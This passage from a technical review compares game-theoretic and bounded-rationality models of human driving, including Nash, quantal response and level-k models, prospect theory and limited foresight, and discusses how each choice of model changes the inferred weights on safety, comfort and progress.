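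The Nash model does not give a single prediction because the game has two equilibria. Either the turning driver goes and the other slows down, or the turning driver waits and the other keeps speed. Every row uses the same payoffs and β, so a driver's beliefs about the other driver can matter more than any plausible change in the reward weights.

### Twenty-five models at one junction

*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compared 25 such models on drone footage of a busy junction in Waterloo, Canada. The footage covers 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians, with 43,765 decision points.

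They set up a new game every second for each vehicle turning left or right. The other players are the vehicles in lanes that cross its path and the vehicles leading them. Each driver first chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting for oncoming traffic or turning, in a normal or an aggressive version. The driver then chooses a five-second trajectory that carries it out.

Utility is a weighted sum of distance from other vehicles, respect for pedestrians' right of way, and progress. Sarkar and Czarnecki set the weights by hand at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

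Nobody can consider every path another car might take, so the models differ in which paths the driver imagines:

- With a single sample, the driver imagines one typical trajectory for each manoeuvre, along the middle of the lane.
- With bounds sampling, the driver adds the extremes, meaning the edges of the lane and the highest and lowest speeds that suit the manoeuvre.
- With Gaussian sampling, the driver adds random variations around the typical trajectory.

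Drivers judge the larger samples by their best or worst case, giving five ways to handle trajectories. Sarkar and Czarnecki combined these with five ways to choose a manoeuvre: two level-0 rules, two mixtures of level-0 and level-1 drivers, and Nash equilibrium with quantal errors. The mixtures put about half the drivers at each level.

Nash equilibrium with quantal errors and bounds sampling performed best overall. Drivers' actual manoeuvres lost them the least utility under this model. It also had the highest precision parameter (β), at 190.8, and the lowest AIC values, at −267.56 when trajectories were judged by their worst case and −263.96 when they were judged by their best case.

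To test how well each model predicts manoeuvres, Sarkar and Czarnecki fitted it to a random 75% of the data and computed the log-likelihood of the manoeuvres in the remaining 25%, repeating this 30 times. Four of the five Nash models predicted better than all the level-0 and level-1 models. The fifth, which assumes that drivers consider only one typical trajectory per manoeuvre, was the worst of all 25 models. A car with too little computing power to evaluate more than one trajectory per manoeuvre would therefore predict other drivers better with a simpler model.

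In the prediction test, Gaussian sampling predicted better than bounds sampling when drivers judged trajectories by the worst case, and the two didn't differ significantly when drivers judged by the best case. The evidence for the Nash model is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of imagining trajectories.

The prediction test also deserves more weight than the other measures. A model of choices from a list of manoeuvres cannot have a likelihood above one, so its AIC cannot be negative. The reported AICs are negative, which suggests that they were calculated from the probability density of the utility errors. Each model computes its own errors, so these AICs would refer to different data and could not be used to rank the models.

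The precision parameter has a related weakness. When a game has several equilibria, the Nash model measures a driver's error from the nearest one. In the invented left turn, going and waiting would both count as perfect play, even though the model cannot predict which the driver will choose. Held-out likelihood penalises this failure to predict because the model gives each action only a 50% chance.

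Even the prediction test falls short of the standard for a fair comparison. Each road user contributes about 11 decision points, and Sarkar and Czarnecki do not mention keeping all of a vehicle's decisions in the same subset when they split the data. Models with so few parameters can hardly memorise one vehicle's behaviour, but repeated observations of the same road users make the differences between models look more certain than they are.

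The comparison also covers only part of the question, because the study ranks ways of reasoning about other drivers, given noisy choice and one set of weights. All 25 models use the same general form of noisy choice and a five-second horizon. None includes prospect theory, a reaction delay or evidence accumulation, and QRE is not among them.

### The situation mattered more than the model

Sarkar and Czarnecki let the precision parameter depend on the situation. It varied far more between situations than between models. For the Nash model with bounds sampling and best-case judgement, the averages include:

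| Situation | Precision |
|---|---|
| Preparing to turn left | 27.7 |
| Turning left | 56.8 |
| Preparing to turn right | 79.0 |
| Turning right | 385.9 |
| At least 10 seconds until the light turns yellow or red | 37.7 |
| Less than 10 seconds until the light turns green | 263.4 |
| Pedestrian present | 57.1 |
| No pedestrian | 90.1 |

An option that is worse than the best one by 0.01 units of utility is 76% as likely to be chosen at a precision of 27.7, but 2% as likely at 385.9. Sarkar and Czarnecki conclude that no single model suits every situation.

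Almost any model predicts that drivers will wait at red lights, because waiting is usually the only sensible option, so high precision there does not necessarily mean that drivers are more rational. The low precision before left turns may reflect confused drivers, or it may mean that the hand-set weights are wrong for left turns. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, warn that the precision parameter can absorb drivers' indifference between options, their uncertainty about several goals, and any failure of the model to describe how they decide.

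That 2021 study also shows how much the scoring rule can matter. It tested models on 1,678 left and right turns from Waterloo and from German junctions. In one simple rule, a driver waits if waiting is safe enough and otherwise proceeds. This rule matched 82% to 92% of the turns, depending on place and direction, while quantal level-k matched only 18% to 44%.

This is a poor test of quantal level-k. The simple rule counted as a match if any level of required safety would produce the observed behaviour. Quantal level-k counted as a match only if it gave the observed behaviour a probability of at least 50%, using precision values from an earlier study rather than values fitted to these drivers. The simple rule's success mostly confirms that turning drivers usually give way.

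### Would other weights change the winner?

Sarkar and Czarnecki suggest repeating their comparison with weights learned from the data. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2023) does much of this for 1,667 junction games, 2,441 roundabout games and 288 games at a pedestrian crossing.

The first test was whether any weights on safety and progress could make each driver's choice optimal. With a weighted sum, such weights existed in 100% of games, whether the driver was assumed to follow Nash equilibrium, maxmax or maxmin. In one example, a driver can wait, with a safety score of 0.5 and a progress score of 0.1, or turn in front of a car that is speeding up, with scores of −0.9 and 1. Waiting is optimal if the weight on safety is above 0.39, and turning is optimal if it is below. If the analyst can choose new weights for every decision,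 no decision can count against a rationality assumption.

A stricter reward made the assumptions easier to tell apart. Under this version, the driver considers only safety until an option is safe enough, and then considers only progress. The percentage of games in which some safety threshold made the driver's choice optimal was:

| Assumption | Junction | Roundabout | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
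| Nash | 68% | 97% | 100% |
| Maxmax | 72% | 57% | 67% |
| Maxmin | 72% | 57% | 64% |

Nash equilibrium explains far more choices at the roundabout and the crossing but slightly fewer at the junction. However, these results measure fit with one free threshold per driver and game. The method also checks Nash against the other road user's actual move, which the driver may not have foreseen.

The 2023 study then used a regression tree to predict the weights from speed, manoeuvre, type of location and assumed way of reasoning. Every type of game model tested predicted new decisions more accurately with these weights than with equal ones. A comparison that fixes the weights by hand, as the 2020 study did, could therefore favour whichever assumption happens to suit those weights.

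### Quantal response in newer recordings

*EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) provides the best likelihood comparison for QRE. They trained simulated drivers on Waymo's recordings and tested them on separate scenes. They measured the negative log-likelihood of the real actions in bits. Lower is better, and each additional bit halves the probability assigned to those actions.

| Model | Assumption about drivers | Bits per action |
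|---|---|---|
| EvoQRE | Quantal response equilibrium | 2.83 |
| VBD | None (learns from data) | 2.87 |
| GR2 | Level-k | 2.94 |
| CHARMS | Level-k with social reasoning | 2.98 |
| CCE-MASAC | Perfect rationality | 3.44 |
| Behaviour cloning | None (imitates directly) | 3.45 |

The quantal response model assigns about 53% more probability to drivers' real actions than the perfectly rational model does. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because both models use the same neural network to simulate traffic. But the models differ in more than noise, because the perfectly rational model also lets drivers coordinate their actions through a shared signal.

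The advantage over level-k is much smaller, at 8% more probability, and those models differ in many other ways. VBD, which generates traffic without assuming that drivers maximise anything, performs about as well as EvoQRE. A model can therefore predict driving well without any theory of rationality.

Pham and colleagues also fitted the rationality parameter to human driving. It averaged 7.2, with about 9.1 for motorway merging and 5.4 for left turns across traffic. Left turns also had low precision in Waterloo, and in both cases the cause may be the reward rather than the drivers. Raising the parameter from 5 to 10 made little difference to the fit, which went from 2.85 to 2.81 bits.

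*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models left turns using drone data from two Florida junctions. Its quantal response equilibrium (QRE) model predicts whether each driver will accelerate, brake or hold speed, and has a separate rationality parameter, learned from the data, for each distance from the point where the paths cross. It correctly predicted 78.8% of the turning drivers' actions and 78.5% of the oncoming drivers'. The oncoming drivers' rationality parameter rose as they approached the crossing point, while the turning drivers' peaked 12 metres from it.

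These accuracies probably overstate how well the model would predict new drivers, because the dataset has only 819 frames and Lian and colleagues kept the version of the model that scored best on the test data. They compared QRE with Nash equilibrium only in simulation, where QRE drivers cleared the junction in 9.1 seconds on average and Nash drivers in 10.2. Shorter crossing times in simulation are not evidence that real drivers behave as QRE predicts.

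### Rationality that changes with time

Wang and colleagues (2022) instead let rationality vary during the decision in a QRE model of lane changes. The rationality parameter starts at one value and approaches another at a fitted learning rate, to represent drivers who become more certain as they watch the traffic.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that β follows 5 − 4exp(−t/2), with t in seconds, and changing lanes is worth half a point more than staying. The driver changes lanes 62% of the time at the start, 85% after two seconds and 90% after four. An analyst who assumed a constant β would take the early mistakes as evidence of weak preferences.

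The shrinking boundaries in some evidence accumulation models instead lower β as an oncoming car approaches. Both effects could be real, since drivers can decide better after watching for longer but worse under time pressure. Nobody seems to have fitted both effects to the same decisions.

Wang and colleagues reported an accuracy above 91.5% on NGSIM and did better than an earlier game model. How impressive that accuracy is depends on how often drivers in the test changed lanes, because if one outcome is much more common, a model can score highly just by always predicting it.

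### The 2026 cut-in study

*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* tested that model on a harder problem, predicting cut-ins in the German highD recordings. A case qualifies if the next lane has a gap of 1 to 4.5 seconds and the difference in speed is moderate, both for at least a second. It is labeled a cut-in if the driver completes the lane change within the next three seconds, and "stay" otherwise. About 78.5% of the 880,545 samples are "stay".

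The study compared Wang and colleagues' model with four QRE models with utilities learned from the data. Precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of actual cut-ins that the model predicted.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision, as reported | Recall | Precision implied by the recall figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% | 29% |
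| Learned, basic | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% | 48% |
| Learned, with a responsive second driver | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% | 54% |
| Learned, with recent history | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% | 44% |
| Learned, with simulated car following | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% | 38% |
| Always predict "stay" | 78.5% | None | 0% | None |

Always predicting "stay" is more accurate than every model. The study acknowledges this and explains that the training deliberately lowered accuracy to catch more of the rare cut-ins. That is reasonable for a warning system, but it made the predicted cut-in probabilities too high, so the study provides no useful likelihood for comparing rationality assumptions. The model with the best precision misses three-quarters of cut-ins, and a different model has the best recall.

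The 4.4% precision for the earlier model cannot be right if 21.5% of the test cases were cut-ins. The model caught 39% of them, or about 8.4 per 100 cases. For only 4.4% of its predictions to be correct, it would have had to predict about 191 cut-ins per 100 cases. The 5.3% in the fifth row is impossible for the same reason.

The last column gives precision recalculated from the shares of cut-ins and "stay" cases that each model got right. The recalculated values are close to the reported ones for the first three learned models but far higher for the other two. If the recall figures are correct, the learned utilities still helped. The model with recent history beats the earlier model on both precision and recall, but its precision is about one and a half times as high, not ten times.

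Even a large gain would be weak evidence about rationality, because all five models assume drivers choose by quantal response and differ mainly in their utility functions. Wang and colleagues built theirs from predicted acceleration and the braking needed to avoid a crash, while the new models use learned weights on up to 25 features of the cut-in. The comparison can't show whether the earlier model's time-varying rationality helped or hurt, because the utilities also differ.

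The learned models are also barely game-theoretic. In the basic version and the next two, cutting in has the same value whether or not the other driver yields, so predicting that driver's response does not affect the choice. These three versions are mathematically ordinary noisily optimal models of one driver. A version in which cutting in is worth more when the other driver yields would test whether strategic reasoning improves the fit.

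### The results side by side

No published study appears to compare models based on distorted risk, short horizons, delays, evidence accumulation and strategic reasoning on the same recordings of natural traffic. The closest substitute is to compare results from separate studies.

| Assumption | Data | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent risk measures (Singh and colleagues) | 10 people following a car in a simulator | Expected cost with the same features | Distance error about 11% lower on new driving |
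| Prospect theory (roundabout study) | 67 pairs of cars in real traffic | Time-to-collision rule | 95% correct instead of 82% |
| Limited foresight (Kim and colleagues) | 47 people in a driving task | Unlimited foresight | 72% correct instead of 63%, but "do nothing" scores 79% |
| Evidence accumulation with shrinking boundaries (Zgonnikov and colleagues) | 16 drivers in a simulator | Accumulation with constant boundaries | None for choices, better for response times |
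| Nash with quantal errors (Sarkar and Czarnecki) | 3,913 road users at a real junction | Noisy level-0 and level-1 models | Higher held-out likelihood in four of five versions |
| Quantal response (Pham and colleagues) | Waymo's recordings of real traffic | Perfect rationality; level-k | 0.61 bits; 0.11 bits |
| Learned utilities with quantal response (the cut-in study) | highD recordings of real traffic | Wang and colleagues' model | Better precision and recall, but less accurate than "always stay" |

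The gains are in different units, and a gain can be large simply because it was measured against a weak baseline, such as the crude rule in the roundabout study.

The clearest result is that noisy choice predicts drivers much better than perfect optimisation does. Among noisy models, those in which drivers anticipate each other have the best support from real traffic, mainly at junctions. Nobody has added distorted risk and a shorter planning horizon to such a model one at a time, so it is unknown whether either would still improve it.

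The best assumption may depend on the driving situation. A driver waiting to turn left has to predict what someone else will do and decide before the gap closes, so strategic reasoning and evidence accumulation could both matter. On an open motorway, the same driver may not need to predict anyone's actions, and the planning horizon could matter more. If so, each assumption's average fit across all driving would mostly reflect which situations were recorded.

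## How much do the weights on safety, comfort and progress depend on the assumption?

Finding out what drivers care about requires the reward weights as well as good predictions. A weight inferred from the same observation can be several times larger under one choice model than under another.

### One gap under several assumptions

In an invented example, a driver is waiting to pull out. Taking the next gap would certainly save 6 seconds but carries a 5% chance of having to brake hard. The driver takes gaps like this half the time, so going and waiting must be about equally good. Let B be the number of seconds this driver would give up to avoid braking hard once.

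Under expected utility, the 6 seconds saved must equal 5% of B, so B is 120 seconds. Under CPT with linear values, the chance of braking gets a weight w(0.05) of about 0.115 and the loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain, so B is about 23 seconds. If a reaction delay meant that the driver was responding to an earlier moment, when the chance looked like 3%, B would be 200 seconds under expected utility.

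| Assumption about the driver | Equation | Value of avoiding one hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 6 = 0.05 × B | 120 s |
| Extra weight on losses only | 6 = 2.25 × 0.05 × B | 53 s |
| Distorted probability only | 6 = 0.115 × B | 52 s |
| CPT with both | 6 = 2.25 × 0.115 × B | 23 s |
| Delay, so the chance looked like 3% | 6 = 0.03 × B | 200 s |
| Braking lies beyond the planning horizon | B does not appear | Unknown |

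In the last row, the driver must be hesitating for some other reason, such as a dislike of accelerating hard, and the choice provides no information about B.

Random error makes no difference here, because a noisily optimal driver picks two equally good options equally often whatever β is. The CPT estimate does depend on the reference point. A driver who is running late may see waiting as a loss of 6 seconds. Loss aversion then applies to both options and cancels out, which raises the estimate from 23 to 52 seconds.

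A riskier gap could help distinguish these explanations. If the chance of hard braking is 20%, the expected-utility driver needs to save 24 seconds to be indifferent, while the CPT driver needs only about 13. But a driver who always judges the chance to be three-fifths of its true value, and for whom B is 200, also needs 24 seconds. Varying the risk can therefore reveal distorted probabilities of the CPT kind, but it cannot distinguish a proportional misjudgement from a lower weight on braking.

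That ambiguity is harmless for predicting this driver, but it matters if an automated car uses the weights to drive on the person's behalf. If B is really 200, a car that estimates risk correctly should take a 20% chance of hard braking only when doing so saves at least 40 seconds. With a B of 120, it would take that chance to save only 24 seconds, and the ride would be rougher than the passenger wants.

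*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) examines this kind of mistake in robot navigation. When the simulated user was sensitive to risk, a learner that assumed CPT recovered a better reward than one that assumed expected utility. A learner that assumes expected utility can wrongly attribute an aversion to risk to a dislike of the outcome itself. The study did not test this with people, whose attitudes to risk may not follow the CPT formula.

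### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues compared many biases within one framework. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state for a perfectly rational planner:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

For each action a, the planner multiplies the value of every possible next state s′ by its probability and adds the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. Each bias changes one part of this calculation.

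| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Better actions are only more likely | Random error |
| Probabilities P | Raise each to the power n and rescale | Too much faith in control when n is above one |
| Probabilities P | Give good outcomes more probability, or less | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward r | Shrink large rewards and enlarge losses | Loss aversion |
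| Sum of present and future reward | Count mainly the most intense moment | Neglect of duration |
| Discount factor γ | Lower it, or stop counting after h steps | Short-sightedness |

Their loss-averse planner does not distort probabilities, so it represents only part of prospect theory.

In one set of tests, Chan and colleagues created 20 small artificial worlds and considered 64 possible rewards in each. They observed up to 30 actions by a simulated person and calculated the probability of the true reward. Treating a biased person as noisily optimal could make this probability lower than 1 in 64, the value an analyst would assign if they ignored the behaviour.

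In one of their grid examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to enter the plan. The noisily optimal model can explain the walk only if the distant reward isn't much larger. More walks like this would make the analyst more confident in that wrong conclusion.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the noisily optimal model, because Chan and colleagues fixed its β at 10. Ghosal and colleagues later found that setting β too high is especially harmful, and that fitting it reduces the damage from short-sightedness. So some of the harm probably came from setting β too high rather than from leaving out the bias.

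Even a rough model of the bias helped. When the simulated person ignored rewards more than a few steps ahead, an analyst who assumed steep discounting did better than one who assumed only random error. The same was true when the person discounted steeply and the analyst assumed a cut-off.

### Why a short-sighted driver can reveal more

In the driving scene mentioned earlier, a simulated driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars. Chan and colleagues gave the driver a planning horizon of three, five or seven steps and one of four weights on keeping its preferred speed. The analyst knew the horizon exactly.

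| Horizon | Average probability given to the true weight | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Reward earned with the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The probabilities are geometric means calculated from the reported log losses. The last two columns come from a separate test with the Laplace approximation and a single set of true weights. A similarity of 1 means the ratios between the weights are right. The best possible reward is 1, and a car that went straight on at constant speed would get 0.

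With a seven-step horizon, the driver merged between the two cars whatever its weight on speed, so the analyst could only guess among four weights. With a shorter horizon, the driver left the road to overtake if that weight was high enough. The probabilities are what an analyst would get if two of the four weights led to overtaking at three steps and only one did at five. In that case, the analyst could tell from the driving only whether the weight was among those that led to overtaking.

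The bottom row also shows that testing a reward by how well a car drives with it can miss large errors in the weights. The inferred weights were badly wrong but still earned 86% of the best possible reward in the same scene. The search began at the true weights, so a poor starting point cannot explain the error.

This is good evidence that bias can be informative, but the simulated drivers are very unlike human ones. The simulation ran in steps of 0.1 seconds, so if the planner used the same steps, even the longest horizon was only 0.7 seconds. Few real drivers leave the road to overtake. A scene with a free lane for passing might have revealed the far-sighted driver's weight on speed just as well.

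In the artificial worlds, every bias except loss aversion could, at some strength, make choices more informative than perfect rationality would. Random error is the simplest example. A perfectly rational driver always picks the better option, whether it is better by one point or by ten. With β at one, a noisy driver picks the worse option 27% of the time when the difference is one point, and about once in 22,000 choices when it is ten. But an analyst can infer the size of the difference from these mistakes only if β is known, because larger weights and a larger β have the same effect on choices.

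### Can a nearly correct model give badly wrong weights?

Most analysts hope that their choice model is roughly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan asked how large an error in the weights could result from an error in the choice model, which they measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual action probabilities.

In their bad case, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward has one unknown weight, θ. Large numbers earn more when θ is near 1, and small numbers earn more when it is near 0. The person is noisily optimal, except that when θ is almost 0, they hugely overvalue a tiny range of numbers around 1. An analyst who sees them pick 1 infers that θ is about 1 when it is about 0. Narrowing the range brings the analyst's model arbitrarily close to the person's behaviour without reducing the error in θ.

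Such a person is very unlikely, because the bias has to sit exactly on the actions that the analyst happens to record. Hong and colleagues make this point themselves. They then prove a more hopeful result for choice models that are strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the weights, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. Under this condition,

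average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore halves the largest error the bound allows.

For a noisily optimal driver with a fixed list of options, the curvature is the variance of the features across those options. In the earlier example, a driver behind a slow car can keep lane, overtake or brake. If only the weight on risk is unknown, the curvature is the variance of risk across these three options, which is 0.014, so 2/c is at least 141. A divergence of 0.01 is small, about the difference between choosing an option 50% and 57% of the time, but the bound still allows an error of about 1.2 in a weight whose true value is −3.

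The actual error may be much smaller, but the guarantee is weak unless the options differ clearly in risk. The guarantee is even weaker for short-sightedness. With five actions, rewards of at most one point per step, and discount factors of 0.98 for the driver and 0.99 for the analyst, the formula of Hong and colleagues gives an upper limit of 500 on the divergence, which is too high to be useful in practice.

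The condition can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give a grid example in which moving up is best when the unknown weight is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Something similar could happen on a motorway. A driver who cares little about speed may move to the slower lane to let others pass, and one who cares a lot may move there to overtake on the inside, while a driver between the two stays in lane. If the lane change were the only observation, two very different weights on progress would fit it well.

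Their experiments nevertheless support the hopeful result. Ten people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them. They then inferred the pad's position using models that mixed near-optimal play with this imitation in different proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the share of imitation increased.

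However, each step in that experiment moves the model towards the right answer. Researchers usually add one bias at a time, which can make the weights less accurate. Suppose the driver in the gap example both follows CPT and misjudges the chance as 3%. The true value of B is then about 31 seconds. An analyst who assumes expected utility gets 120 seconds, and one who corrects only for the delay gets 200, which is further from the true value.

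Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling every weight counts as a large error, even though the driver's priorities stay the same. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs count as close, even though they lead to opposite behaviour. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases.

Skalse and Abate prove that, under a measure based on how rewards rank policies, even a tiny error about the consequences of actions can be as harmful as a tiny error in the discount factor. In the gap example, suppose we add one point to every clean passage and subtract 19 points from every hard braking. For an analyst who believes the chance of braking is 5%, the changes cancel on average and the predictions stay the same. For a driver who believes it is 3%, going becomes 0.4 points more attractive. Multiplying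 both changes by 1,000 still leaves the analyst's predictions the same, so the analyst cannot use the recorded choices to rule out even changes that large.

The two results differ largely because they allow different rewards. The calculation of B fixed the value of a clean passage at 6 seconds, which excludes these changes and limits the error to 120 seconds rather than 200. As with the discount factor, a reward with a few readable features is therefore probably safer to interpret than a neural network that can assign any reward to any situation, provided the features include what the driver cares about.

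### One reasoning level for every driver

Merging adds another way to misestimate the weights, because a driver's choice depends on what they expect the other driver to do. According to *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026), researchers generally choose a model of how drivers interact in advance and use recordings mainly to set its parameters or test it.

In an invented example, a driver gains two points by merging but loses C points if the other driver does not give way. The driver merges half the time. If the driver thinks the other has a 50% chance of giving way, C is 4. An analyst whose model sets that chance at 90% infers a C of 20, and so concludes that the driver cares much more about safety.

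*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) infers both the reward weights and how deeply each driver reasons about the other. It uses a quantal level-k model, in which a level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects. The method first treats all levels as equally likely for each driver. For each half second of driving, it raises the probability of the levels that best predict what the driver just did. It then adjusts the weights on progress, comfort and safety to make the recorded merges more likely, and repeats both steps.

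Tian and colleagues fitted the model to 30 forced merges from the INTERACTION recordings and tested it on 15 others. They compared it with a model in which every driver is at level 1, and with one that assigns leader and follower roles in advance. In the leader–follower model, each driver responds as if they had known the other's actual path beforehand.

| Assumption | Merging driver values mainly | Driver with right of way values mainly | Correct yield decisions | Path error |
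|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred for each driver | A balance of all three | Progress and comfort | 93% | 10.86 |
| Everyone at level 1 | Safety and comfort | Safety and comfort | 73% | 17.38 |
| Fixed leader and follower | Safety and comfort | Safety in some runs, progress in others | 60% | 24.02 |

When the model assumes one level for everyone, both drivers seem cautious. When Tian and colleagues inferred the levels instead, the fitted model gave the recorded merges a higher likelihood, and the driver with the right of way no longer seemed to put much weight on safety. They find this plausible because drivers with priority tend to leave safety to the other driver.

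The leader–follower result is the most worrying. Tian and colleagues fitted the same model to the same recordings 15 times from random starting weights, and got two different accounts of the driver with the right of way, depending on the starting weights. An analyst who ran the fitting only once would have found only one of these accounts.

Tian and colleagues make a good case that the assumed reasoning level affects the weights, but they have weaker evidence that the new weights are right. The success rates are consistent with 14, 11 and 9 correct decisions out of 15, so the best model's lead over the level-1 model may rest on only three merges. They do not explain how they set the levels for the test merges. If they inferred the levels from those same merges, their model had information that the other two lacked. They also assume that each driver's level stays constant, although they noticed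 that drivers sometimes seem to compete for dominance at the start of an encounter.

A wrong assumption can make drivers look more cautious or less cautious than they are. In Singh and colleagues' car-following study, ignoring risk sensitivity raised the relative weight on safety for one driver and lowered it for another. In Kim and colleagues' highway task, the rewards inferred by assuming limited foresight had a correlation of 0.86 with those inferred by assuming unlimited foresight.

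Drivers can also reason well from a false belief. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) gives an example in which two cars block each other because each driver is wrong about which lane the other wants. An observer who assumes that both drivers know each other's goals might conclude that they are unusually cautious. The paper's method instead infers what each driver wants and what each thinks the other wants. This is more realistic, but the paper proves that the inference problem is not convex, so its algorithm guarantees only a locally best answer. The weights could therefore depend on where the search starts, as with the leader–follower model.

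### Does safety have a fixed price?

All the calculations so far assume that drivers add up safety, comfort and progress, so that enough time saved can make up for any risk. A driver may instead rule out every option that falls below some safety threshold and then take the fastest one left. This driver doesn't trade safety for time at any fixed rate, because no time saving makes an option below the threshold acceptable, and extra safety above it doesn't affect the choice.

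Suppose a driver refuses any gap with more than a 5% chance of hard braking, however much time it would save. An analyst who assumes a weighted sum treats 5% as the point of indifference. When the gap saves 6 seconds, the analyst infers that avoiding one hard braking is worth 120 seconds. When a similar gap saves 30 seconds, the inferred value is 600 seconds. The apparent weight on safety is five times as large, even though the driver follows the same rule.

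The threshold is essential to this rule. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a stricter priority, in which the smallest gain in the first objective outweighs any gain in the second. A driver who ranked safety above progress in this way would keep waiting as long as waiting was even slightly safer.

Sarkar and colleagues compared weighted sums with safety thresholds in their 2023 study of junctions, a roundabout and a pedestrian crossing. Some set of weights could explain every choice, but thresholds could not explain them all. The inferred safety weights mostly clustered near their lowest and highest values, and the researchers conclude that drivers usually focus on either safety or progress instead of balancing them.

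The clustering may come from their method. Many weights can explain the same choice, and for drivers who respond to the other driver's action, the method picks the weights that give the chosen option the highest utility. In their example, a driver can wait or turn. Any safety weight above 0.39 explains waiting, and the method picks 1 because waiting scores better on safety than on progress. Any weight below 0.39 explains turning, and the method picks 0. A driver with a weight of 0.39 could therefore appear to care only about safety on one occasion and only about progress on the next.

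The inferred thresholds looked steadier than the weights, differing significantly between speeds in 42% of comparisons, against 72% for the weights. They averaged close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. But when a range of thresholds fits a choice, the study plots the midpoint of that range. In the same example, any threshold from −0.9 to 1 is consistent with waiting, and the midpoint is 0.05. The thresholds may therefore look steady partly because one choice gives little information about them.

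Their formula can also rank an option that fails the safety threshold above one that passes. It scores an option by its safety if it fails the threshold and by its progress if it passes, then compares these scores across options. With a threshold of 0.5, an option with a safety score of 0.4 would beat a safe one with a progress score of 0.1. A strict safety-first rule, which always prefers options above the threshold, might explain a different share of the choices.

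Prediction is a better test, because the model can't be given a new weight or threshold for every decision. For new games, Sarkar and colleagues took these values from their regression tree, which relies partly on the car's speed. Weighted sums were more accurate at junctions and the roundabout, and thresholds at the pedestrian crossing. It is plausible that drivers trade time against risk with other cars but not with pedestrians, although the crossing supplied only 288 of the 4,396 games.

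The use of speed makes even this comparison hard to interpret. Where speed made a significant difference, faster drivers had lower safety weights and lower thresholds. But a driver who has already decided to stop is probably slowing down, so speed may reflect that decision rather than how much the driver values safety.
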